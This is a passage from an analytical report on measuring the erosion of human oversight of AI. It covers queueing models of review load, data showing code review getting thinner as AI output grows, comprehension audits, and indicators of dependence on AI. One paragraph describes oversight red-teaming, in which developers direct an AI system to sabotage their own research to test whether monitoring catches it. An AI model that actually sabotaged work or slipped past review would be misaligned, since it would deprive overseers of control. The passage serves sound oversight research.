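Only the queue passes, and it passes narrowly. If its recovery time doubles to two weeks, it exceeds the limit, so the queue would stop being informative just as the warning became strong. For skills and institutions, capability moves so fast that they may never settle near an equilibrium at all. (Models of reliance on AI show what a fast-changing benefit does in that case.)

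This verdict depends on what counts as a substantial change. If it means ten points on Epoch's index, the change takes almost nine months, which would allow a recovery time of nearly four weeks. A change in capability should count as substantial when it noticeably slows the recovery of the particular queue or skill, but nobody has measured how large that change is.

AI capability also increases in steps. Epoch's list has thirteen successive record-holders between September 2024 and June 2026, one about every seven and a half weeks. A queue that recovers in a week can settle between steps, so its managers could measure its recovery time under each model. An organisation that buys from one supplier gets fewer but larger steps.

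### Is capability outside the system?

AI capability is clearly a control parameter for a hospital, because the hospital's backlog of scans doesn't affect the next AI model. It is doubtful that capability is a control parameter for a company that uses AI to develop AI.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR reached a different result in November, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, which included unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz argues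 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models do not.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for 40 per cent of current progress (0.8 of 2, where 1 is the earlier pace). The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. They rely on Anthropic's own benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to verify. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI speeds up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much", in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is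 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full.

Even if METR is right, capability can still be a control parameter, because the theory allows the driver to feed its own growth as long as it does not depend on the state variable. A hospital would still face the same outside driver, but it would move faster. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the longest usable recovery time would fall from twelve days to six, and the one-week queue would fail too.

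Inside an AI developer, capability can be part of the system rather than an external control parameter. Suppose the state variable is the backlog of AI-written research code that staff have yet to check. If staff clear the backlog by checking less, research speeds up, and the next model arrives sooner and writes more code. Capability and the backlog then affect each other. Capability is also unsuitable as a state variable, because nothing in this loop returns it to a usual level after a disturbance.

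Signs of weakening control can also lead a society to slow the growth of AI capability. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. If such calls succeed, the driver, AI capability, depends on the state, which is how much control society has over AI.

Someone studying a developer would need a control parameter further up the causal chain, perhaps the computing power used for training. Computing power is easier to treat as an outside quantity, but METR was confident that faster growth in it had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so tracking it would not have revealed that acceleration.

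### The rivals

However capable an AI model is, it can weaken a hospital or a ministry only if someone runs it. Four other quantities are more directly related to its use than capability is.

| Candidate | How to measure it | Who determines it | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running agents | Average number at work in a week | The organisation, within its budget | It can multiply overnight, and no count covers a whole society |
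| Autonomy granted | Share of actions that take effect without a person's approval | The organisation | Managers may raise it because the queue is long |
| Access | Share of staff or tasks with permission to use a given model | The supplier and the organisation | It often jumps from none to all |
| Price | Cost of a finished task, including checks | Largely the supplier | It can move either way, and matters little once low |

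No capability scale measures the number of agents. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the time horizon is the same for one agent as for a thousand, even though a thousand agents produce far more work to review. Access and price are easy to record and can explain a sudden change in the data well, but they seldom change gradually enough to drive a slow weakening.

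For a single organisation, the best candidate is the autonomy it grants to AI. Managers can fix it in advance, raise it in small steps and hold it constant while they time how long a queue takes to recover, much as the drone researchers fixed the damage to a propeller before each flight. They would have to keep the same model throughout or record every change of version, because the same permission has different effects when a more capable model holds it. No one can set autonomy this way for a whole society. Capability remains the best-documented driver at that scale, although it probably changes too fast to serve as a control parameter for any but the fastest state variables.

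## Human review capacity against the volume of AI output

If an organisation runs more AI agents, or lets them do more, the people who check the results have more to check. The pressure on them depends on the *load ratio*:

load ratio = output that arrives per day / output that people can check per day

The denominator of the load ratio, *review capacity*, is undefined until someone specifies how thorough the check must be. A team might be able to skim 200 reports a day or read 20 closely. If 40 reports arrive each day, the load ratio is 0.2 for skimming and 2 for close reading.

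The load ratio is a candidate control parameter, and the number of items waiting for review is its natural state variable. Both are much easier to measure than AI capability, and queueing theory predicts how the ratio should affect the backlog.

### How a queue slows down

Suppose that items arrive at random, on average λ a day, and that a reviewer can finish μ a day on average. Review times are random too, with short reviews common and long ones rare (an exponential distribution). Let p(n) be the probability that n items are in the system, including the one under review. When n is at least 1,

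dp(n)/dt = λ·p(n−1) + μ·p(n+1) − (λ + μ)·p(n)

because an arrival turns n − 1 items into n, a finished review turns n + 1 into n, and either event turns n into something else. After a disturbance the probabilities differ from their usual values. That difference is a mixture of patterns, each of which shrinks at its own constant rate γ:

e^(−γt) · (λ/μ)^(n/2) · cos(kn + c)

Here k is how quickly the pattern alternates along the queue, and c adjusts it to the fact that a queue cannot be shorter than zero. Substituting the pattern into the equation gives

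γ = λ + μ − 2√(λμ) · cos k

The patterns that last longest have k near zero, so cos k is almost 1 and γ is almost (√μ − √λ)². The inverse, 1/(√μ − √λ)², is the queue's recovery time, or *relaxation time*. *On the rate of convergence to stationarity of the M/M/N queue* (2010) gives the same rate for a single server. The rate also holds for several servers sharing a queue, with μ as their combined capacity, if the load is high enough.

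With a capacity of 100 items a day, the formula gives these values:

| Arrivals per day | Relaxation time | Mean number in the system | Mean time in the system | Time to clear 100 extra items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.9 days | 4 | 0.05 days | 5 days |
| 95 | 16 days | 19 | 0.2 days | 20 days |
| 99 | 400 days | 99 | 1 day | 100 days |

The relaxation time measures how long the last traces of a disturbance linger, averaged over many such queues. The last column, which is easier to observe, gives the time needed to clear 100 extra items left by an outage. This backlog shrinks by μ − λ items a day. Near saturation, halving the spare capacity doubles the clearing time and quadruples the relaxation time. The average delay is a much weaker signal, because even at 99 arrivals a day an item spends an average of one day in the system, which few managers would find alarming.

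A queue gives more warning than the fold in section 1. The queue's relaxation time rises seventeenfold over the first three quarters of the way from 80 arrivals a day to 100, whereas the fold's recovery time only doubled over the same fraction of the way. By the rough one-tenth figure, however, a substantial change in the load would have to take more than five months at 95 arrivals a day, and about eleven years at 99.

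The queue also has no second stable state. It grows without limit while the load ratio is above 1, and drains when arrivals fall enough to bring the ratio back below 1. A saturated queue therefore shows critical slowing down without hysteresis, as the drones did. Any irreversible change would come from how people respond to a queue that is too long.

### Normal delay, shallower checks

When volume rises, the easiest thing reviewers can do is check less carefully. Suppose arrivals double from 80 to 160 a day and reviewers halve the time they spend on each item. Their capacity doubles to 200 a day and the load ratio stays at 0.8, but the relaxation time falls from 0.9 days to 0.45. The system now looks more resilient by every indicator based on delay, even though the load ratio would be 1.6 at the original depth of checking.

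Items can also leave the review queue unchecked. *Spectral gap of the Erlang A model in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2013) analyses a queue with many servers whose customers may give up waiting. If customers give up faster than a server could serve them, the queue recovers faster as spare capacity shrinks. An organisation that approves overdue items unread has this kind of queue, so its recovery will not slow however overloaded its reviewers are.

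*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where both things seem to have happened. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's programmers submit their work as pull requests. Each is a proposed change to the shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year.

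By April 2026 each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviews with a written comment, which He et al. call substantive, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent of changes, while silent approvals stayed at about half.

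Multiplying these shares by the volume shows where the extra work went. The number of changes with a substantive review rose by about two thirds, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Meanwhile the number of changes that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Each reviewer's capacity for comments thus hardly moved, and the surplus went to silent approval or past people altogether. (A silent approval may follow a careful reading, since good code needs no comment. But it is unlikely that the need for comments fell just fast enough to keep each reviewer's number constant.)

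Overall delays fell after their 2025 peak because more changes were skipping substantive review, so the fall was a misleading sign of recovery. At the peak, the slowest tenth of all changes took more than about 66 hours from start to finish, and this threshold had come down by early 2026. For changes that received a substantive review, the same threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

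The surge was also too fast for the theory to apply. At the company's average growth rate, arrivals would rise from 95 to 100 per cent of a fixed capacity in under three weeks, barely longer than the 16 days a queue at 95 per cent of capacity takes to settle.

Under the thinner review, the share of changes that the company merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that undid earlier changes. Much of the human review may have been redundant, automated review may have replaced it well, or these measures may miss the damage. He et al. take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the measures omit defects nobody reverted, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A high merge rate also proves little if reviewers have become lenient. The measures are even less informative about the point of no return, because a count of reverted changes does not show whether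 anyone at the company could repair the code without AI.

This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, and delay does not always recover as it did there. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which merged changes rose by 98 per cent and review time by 91 per cent. Review time should rise like this in a queue if people keep checking to the same depth, but the figures alone do not establish that they did.

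### Review in open-source projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined review at 224 organisations that publish the code of their AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183 per cent. It rose by 202 per cent for contributors with detectable AI use and by 132 per cent for the others. Detection depends on marks that some AI tools leave in a project's history, so many of the others may have used AI too.

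| Type of change | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The high-volume accounts are the 42 that each had at least 300 changes merged in one quarter. Their share of all merged changes grew from under 5 to about 15 per cent. Humans reviewed 77 per cent of everyone else's merged changes, with and without AI, in both early 2024 and June 2026. The overall fall in human review, from 76 to 68 per cent of merged changes, therefore comes entirely from the high-volume accounts.

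Comments per thousand lines fell much more. By June 2026 they were at 36 per cent of the early 2024 rate for changes with detected AI use and 46 per cent for those without. Much of this fall is because changes got longer. Bodkin and colleagues' figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 to 600 lines, while the number of comments on it fell only from 1.45 to 1.10. Changes with detected AI use averaged about 770 lines but drew almost the same number of comments, 1.11. Reviewers seem to give each change roughly the same amount of attention, whatever its length.

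Whether that leaves too little attention per line depends on the lines. AI tools may write longer code for the same task, and the counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read anyway. Bodkin and colleagues list further caveats:

- The detected AI share, 17 per cent of changes in the last quarter, is a minimum.
- The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes disappears when each project counts in proportion to its contributors instead of its changes.
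- The high-volume accounts qualify by volume alone, and nobody checked whether they use AI.
- In projects that were active in every quarter, review of these accounts' changes fell less, to a quarterly median of 40 per cent.
- Open-source work differs from the private research of the leading AI companies.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence on review coverage from another data set. More than half of the merged changes that AI agents wrote in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to nearly 14 per cent, the usual figure for human-written changes, as people who had at first let agents' work through unchecked began reviewing it.

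For 40 per cent of the agents' changes, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' changes receive more independent review than human changes; otherwise they receive less. Agarwal and colleagues also found less discussion per line for agents' changes, which agrees with the evidence on comments. Together, the two data sets suggest that, outside the high-volume accounts, people still open most changes before merging them but give each line less attention.

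Habit may also make reviewers less careful, even when their workload is constant. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agents' work approved more and commented less over time. A reviewer who has approved fifty sound changes in a row has some reason to relax, but the same record would precede the first serious fault. Telling earned trust from inattention therefore requires testing reviewers on work with known faults, because approval rates could rise in either case.

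### Measuring what people understand

Comments and approvals record what reviewers did, but a reviewer can approve a change, or even comment on it, without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Three proposals are meant to measure understanding or the success of oversight more directly.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues posit a *cognitive integrity threshold*, a level of understanding below which human oversight is no longer meaningful. They would look for it by periodically asking people to explain the work without AI help. The definition does not require a tipping point, since understanding could decline smoothly past the threshold and recover the same way.

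Chan and colleagues propose *oversight red-teaming*, in which an AI developer directs an AI system to sabotage the developer's own research, for example by spoiling experiments, and checks whether its oversight catches the sabotage. They also propose retrospectives that examine what review known defects received and how long they went unnoticed. Retrospectives can only reveal problems after they occur, so they lag behind any loss of oversight. Red-teaming is more promising for early warning because testers choose when to disturb the system and know what reviewers should find. However, Bodkin and colleagues point out that the proposal focuses on automated oversight and leaves out what the people involved understand.

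Their own proposal, the *comprehension audit*, resembles an oral examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, prepare questions in secret, and call in the people responsible at short notice. For perhaps ninety minutes, those people have to explain the design, the code's behaviour, the decisions behind the work and the results. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer. They do not have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field understands. If the team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team can explain it.

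A fictional case in the proposal illustrates what an audit could find. A team's software runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best model to a queue that other teams use. Colleagues have reviewed every change to the software, and all the usual measures look healthy. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes runs that stop early. But when the auditor asks to see where that happens, the team discovers that these runs receive the median score for any part they did not complete. An unfinished run could therefore be promoted, and nobody in the room knows whether one has been.

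No AI company has tried these audits yet, and the number a company could afford limits what they can detect. If a fraction f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. At 10 per cent, 22 audits give a 90 per cent chance. Samples of this size can show that a problem exists but are too small to track its growth. If the failure rate doubled from 10 to 20 per cent between two quarters with 22 audits each, the expected difference would be about one standard error. Audits would work better as an occasional check on measures that are easier to collect, such as review time per line, than as a time series for detecting slowing recovery.

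### Whether AI can raise review capacity

Many engineers would say that AI is about to change human review capacity, which this section has so far treated as nearly fixed. An AI reviewer can catch routine mistakes, summarise a long change and tell people which parts need their attention. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 71 per cent agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. Some said that AI had made this possible by removing low-level faults first. If so, human reviews may improve even as they contain fewer comments per line.

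The same survey found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume. AI reviewers may still help, since the teams furthest behind may have adopted them first, which would hide the benefit. But the finding suggests that they have not yet solved the problem.

Capacity can also grow without AI reviewers if authors do more of the work. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written changes. They describe a *reviewability debt*, the work that falls on reviewers when a change arrives without reasons, tests or a person who will take responsibility for it. Some respondents said they would defer or reject such changes. Requiring authors to supply all three raises the number of items a reviewer can check per day and probably lowers the number that arrive. Newman and colleagues' respondents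 rated organisational support for review and moving work back to authors among the most helpful strategies.

At the pace He and colleagues recorded, however, output volume doubles in about eight months, so a tool that doubled review capacity once would offset only that much growth. To keep the load ratio from rising, capacity would have to keep growing as fast as output. That is conceivable if the same advances drive both, but human reading speed will not contribute.

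An experiment could test whether AI tools raise human reviewers' capacity. An organisation would plant known faults, some of them serious, in a random sample of changes, then assign the changes at random to reviewers with and without AI help, giving everyone the same number of hours. If the tools raise capacity, the reviewers who have them should review more changes and find at least as large a share of the serious faults. If they review more but find a smaller share, the tools have mainly made approval faster. A week later, the organisation could ask both groups to explain some of the changes without AI.

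The planted faults should include mistakes typical of the AI model that wrote the code, because an AI reviewer may share them. Repeating the test after a year would also help, in case the reviewers have lost skill.

Even if AI reviewers work well, a measure of human review capacity needs to specify whether it includes their help. If people can check 500 items a day with an AI reviewer and 100 without it, their capacity is 500 only while the AI reviewer is available and trustworthy. An organisation that wants to know whether it could withdraw its AI systems should record both numbers.

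### Volume and difficulty

More reviewers would fix a shortage of review time, but they would not help if the output were beyond what any of them could understand. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume will threaten to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. The two problems can look identical in the data. Suppose that a reviewer who spends t hours on a change finds a serious fault with probability

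q · (1 − e^(−t/T))

where q is the chance of finding it with unlimited time and T is the time scale on which the reviewer works. Take T as one hour. A hurried reviewer with half an hour and a q of 0.9 finds 35 per cent of the faults. An unhurried one with two hours and a q of 0.4, who is out of their depth, also finds 35 per cent. Two more hours would raise the hurried reviewer's figure to 83 per cent, but the other's only to 39.

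An organisation can run a small test of whether volume is the problem by giving a few reviewers much more time than usual on changes with planted faults. If they find many more faults, volume is the problem, and the organisation can hire people, slow the agents down or demand smaller changes. If they find hardly any more, the load ratio is the wrong quantity to watch, because review capacity at the required depth is close to zero however many people do the work.

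Difficulty may also increase T, with reviewers slowing down before they fail. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers may have found them harder to follow, but it is also possible that developers used AI for more complicated tasks, or that the changes waited longer between replies.

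Researchers working on *scalable oversight* look for ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them, for example by having one AI system criticise another's work for a human judge. They have made progress in limited settings, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production. For now, when a change is too difficult for its reviewers, extra time and staff help little, and the remaining safe choice is to reject it.

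## Measuring society's dependence on AI

An organisation can safely reject AI output only if it can do without it. *Dependence* is how much an organisation or a society would lose, and for how long, if it had to give up an AI system. People often conflate three things when discussing dependence: adoption (who uses AI), integration (how much essential work passes through it) and *substitutability* (how quickly and completely another system, or people, could take over). A firm where everyone tidies emails with a chatbot has high adoption but hardly any dependence, while a payments company with only one AI system, maintained by two engineers, may be unable to operate without it.

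Adoption is the easiest of the three to measure, and it reveals the least about dependence.

### Adoption

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the share that said yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to around 9 per cent in the middle of 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and reported use almost doubled. Ramp, a company that sells corporate payment cards, argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the old wording had missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service.

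On the new question, adoption stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. Late in 2025, slightly over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, so firms' plans may help predict adoption.

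The two series should not be joined. A window of data with its first half at 9 per cent and its second half at 18 has a standard deviation of 4.5 points and an autocorrelation close to 1, purely because of the new wording. The joined series would therefore show a strong early-warning signal in November 2025, although nothing unusual had happened to American business.

Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the Census data for November 2025 to January 2026, puts adoption at 18 per cent of firms, but 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The average adopter therefore has about twice as many employees as the average non-adopter. Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI, because a firm counts as an adopter if it uses AI in just one function, and 57 per cent of adopters use it in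 three or fewer. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the survey covers non-farm businesses with employees, so it leaves out government, households and self-employed people without staff.

User counts include some of these people but have a similar defect. They give equal weight to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week and a pharmacist who checks every prescription with one.

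In British finance, the share of firms using AI is almost no longer a useful measure of how much they depend on it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2026 that 86 per cent of 196 responding firms used AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). That figure can rise by only 14 more points, however much more the firms come to rely on AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

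### Integration

Integration is the share of essential work that passes through AI. The first difficulty is deciding which work is essential. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, offers a usable test in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet its main legal obligations.

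The British survey comes close to applying this test, because it asks firms to rate how material each AI system is to them. Firms rated about 7 per cent of their systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16 per cent in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The number of highly material systems rose over the same period, so the total number of systems must have grown at least 2.3-fold (16 divided by 7). Firms probably added many minor tools, which diluted the share. Someone tracking integration should therefore follow the number of important systems, or preferably the work they do, rather than their share of all systems.

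Firms also vary widely around the average. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43 per cent of all systems but 62 per cent of the highly material ones. That works out to about one in ten of their systems being highly material, compared with about one in twenty at other firms.

Another measure is what AI agents may do without a person's approval. Of the 105 firms that answered the full British survey, 80 per cent used agents to support people's decisions, 46 per cent let agents act within fixed rules, and 22 per cent let them act but required approval for certain actions. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve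 outcomes for customers.

These figures are reassuring about autonomy, but they are a poor guide to integration. A lender might receive 1,000 loan applications a day, use AI to summarise each one, and have five loan officers make every decision. No AI agent would have authority to act. Without the summaries, however, each officer could read only 40 applications a day. Together they could handle 200, so four fifths of the lender's work would stop. A survey would measure integration better by asking firms how much of their essential work they could complete tomorrow without AI.

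Behaviour can sometimes be a more reliable measure of dependence on AI than managers' answers. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that trading volume and price variation in financial markets were associated with ChatGPT outages. Such an effect reveals use that investors might never have reported.

### Substitutability

The Financial Stability Board lists several possible indicators of substitutability: the relative cost and performance of AI services, the number of competing suppliers, the number of firms whose AI comes bundled with the computing infrastructure it runs on, and estimates of how much switching would cost and how long it would take. Only the last indicator measures substitutability directly. The Board surveyed financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found little evidence that any were assessing the substitutability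 of AI services in depth.

Most of the available data concern market concentration. The British survey found that the three largest suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of firms' relationships with cloud and computing companies, and 54 per cent of those with companies that provide access to AI models. In earlier surveys, the three largest model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of those that firms named in 2024 and 18 per cent in 2022, though the questions may have differed. These shares are based on the number of relationships, so a small trial counts as much as a system that screens every payment.

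Market concentration does not determine how easily a given firm can substitute one supplier for another. A firm may be able to replace one of three giant suppliers in an afternoon, while another may be unable to leave a tiny supplier whose software runs through all its records. Concentration matters most when many firms have to switch at once. If a supplier with 10 per cent of the market fails, the others need to serve 11 per cent more demand. If a supplier with 40 per cent fails, they need to serve two thirds more, and they may not have enough computing capacity. Switching would then take far longer than a firm measured when it switched alone. UK Finance, the financial industry's trade body, points out that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could also disrupt many firms at once.

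The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, scores substitutability when it ranks the banks whose failure would do the most damage. A bank's score depends on its share of activities such as payments and the safekeeping of securities. The score therefore reflects how much work others would have to take over, but not how long they would need. A similar score for AI suppliers would also omit the time needed to replace them.

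To switch AI systems, a bank has to choose a replacement, agree a contract, adapt its software, test the results and satisfy its own risk managers. The last step may be slow, because 54 per cent of respondents to the British survey had difficulty applying their rules on model risk to models from outside suppliers. In the same survey, 24 per cent claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, against 77 per cent for those they build. Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants in Bank of England discussions also noted that switching could become harder as models become embedded in agents.

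A firm can measure its switching time convincingly only by switching. It could run one service on its fallback for a day every quarter and record how long the change took and how much work the service completed. Few firms seem to do this. The British firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

### Rules for critical suppliers

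European regulators have begun to identify the technology suppliers that financial firms could not easily do without. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms keep registers of their contracts for technology services. The European supervisory authorities used these registers to designate 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. They considered systemic relevance, concentration and substitutability, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

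A register of contracts is a good start for measuring dependence because it records who relies on whom for what, but it can miss a good deal of AI. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract and depend indirectly on their suppliers' suppliers. Some firms also classify a bought model as their own once they have modified it.

In Britain, the Treasury designates critical suppliers and the financial regulators oversee them. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year. The first four designations, announced in July, were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury later added BlackRock, Bloomberg,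 Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Some of the nine supply AI models, but none is mainly an AI developer.

The number of designated suppliers does not measure dependence. It rose from zero to nine in a few months because the Treasury began making designations, and the Treasury expects it to remain small. The regime's scope is also narrow. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) states that oversight covers only the systemic services a supplier provides to finance, and that financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. The FCA expects those firms to maintain fallback options and to understand any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Test results for those fallbacks,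 if firms reported them, would be more useful for measuring dependence than the list of designated suppliers.

### A worked example

Adoption, integration and switching time can be combined in a rough formula:

dependence = share of the firm that uses AI × share of that part's essential work that passes through AI × days needed to switch

The result is in days of lost output. Firm A uses AI in 90 per cent of its business, where it handles only 10 per cent of the essential work, and the firm can switch in one day. Its dependence is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 days, or less than an hour of an eight-hour working day. Firm B uses AI in only 20 per cent of its business, but AI handles 80 per cent of the essential work there, and a switch takes 90 days. Its dependence is 0.2 × 0.8 × 90 = 14.4 days. A survey of adoption would rank A far above B, though B would lose 160 times as much output.

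The formula's result depends on the assumptions that essential work is spread evenly across the firm, that all the affected work stops at once and resumes at once after the switch, and that everything else carries on as usual.

| Assumption | Firm A (days) | Firm B (days) | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the formula | 0.09 | 14.4 | 160 times |
| The integration figure already refers to the whole firm | 0.1 | 72 | 720 times |
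| Work resumes steadily during the switch | 0.045 | 7.2 | 160 times |
| Nothing else can proceed without the AI step | 1 | 90 | 90 times |

The second row is there to prevent double-counting adoption, which is an easy mistake to make. If a manager reports that AI handles 80 per cent of the whole firm's essential work, that figure already reflects adoption, so the calculation should leave out the adoption term.

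B is more dependent than A in every row. Even if all six figures were wrong by a factor of two in the direction that most weakens this ranking, the ratio would shrink 64-fold and B would still be 2.5 times as dependent as A. Errors that large would make it impossible to rank two firms whose results differed only threefold.

A more serious limitation is that the formula treats all days of lost output as equally harmful. B would lose 16 per cent of its output for 90 days, which it might survive. A hospital that lost all its output for 14.4 days would harm many more people, yet the formula gives both the same figure. The results for single firms also can't be added up to give a result for society, because one firm's customers can go to its competitors only if the competitors are still working.

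The formula also does not specify what the firm switches to. A's one day might be the time it takes to connect another company's model. If A had to give up AI altogether and needed 300 days to hire and train people, its dependence would be 27 days. If B's 90 days already refer to a return to human work, A would be the more dependent firm. Every organisation therefore needs two figures, one for losing its current supplier and one for losing AI altogether. Models that anyone can download and run, which the Financial Stability Board expects to reduce reliance on particular suppliers, can greatly lower the first figure without changing the second.

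### The comparison with electricity

Society depends on electricity far more than on AI. In a rich country, almost every organisation uses it, almost all essential work needs it, and it has no substitute apart from generators and batteries. Yet people remain in control of it and can close a power station, dismiss a supplier or change how the grid runs. If people can depend on something this much and still control it, it is hard to see why a rising measure of dependence on AI would signal a point of no return.

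The objection holds against treating dependence as a measure of lost control. In practice, society can no longer withdraw completely from electricity, but it can still correct and replace the systems that supply it. Losing the option to withdraw matters little because a faulty power station can be repaired, or another station can supply the same current.

Correction and replacement are less certain for AI. Engineers are much better at finding the fault in a turbine than the cause of a model's behaviour, and a replacement model may share the fault of the one it replaces. If both remedies failed, only withdrawal would be left, and the harm it caused would depend on how much society relied on the AI. High dependence is therefore dangerous only when people can neither correct faults nor find sound replacements.

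Unlike electricity, AI can also inform decisions about its own use. A ministry that relies on AI for its analysis may use the same system to estimate the cost of giving it up. An error or bias in the system could then affect whether the ministry withdraws it.

Hospitals have become less dependent on the electricity grid where it matters most without using less electricity, because backup generators keep operating theatres running through a power cut. For AI, the equivalent measure to target is the share of essential services with a recently tested fallback.

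### State or slow parameter

Dependence changes more slowly than AI capability. In the British survey, outside suppliers' share of the highly material systems rose from 35 to 53 per cent in two years. If that counts as a substantial change, a state variable has roughly a tenth of that time, or about ten weeks, to recover, compared with twelve days based on the doubling of METR's time horizon. Integration could therefore be a control parameter for queues and most day-to-day services. For a single firm, integration is also external if the managers fix it in advance.

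Integration is less clearly external over several years and for a whole society, because lost skill can increase reliance on AI. Even as a state variable, it would be a poor source of early-warning signals, because nothing brings it back to a usual level while it keeps growing. The data are also too sparse, since fewer than half of the authorities in the Financial Stability Board's survey collected information on AI every year, and none did so more often.

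Using the whole formula as the control parameter and recovery time after AI failures as the sign of resilience would be circular. The formula contains the switching time, which is itself a recovery time after a large disturbance, so the parameter and the measured recovery time would rise together even if integration had no effect. It is safer to use integration alone as the parameter and to measure recovery separately.

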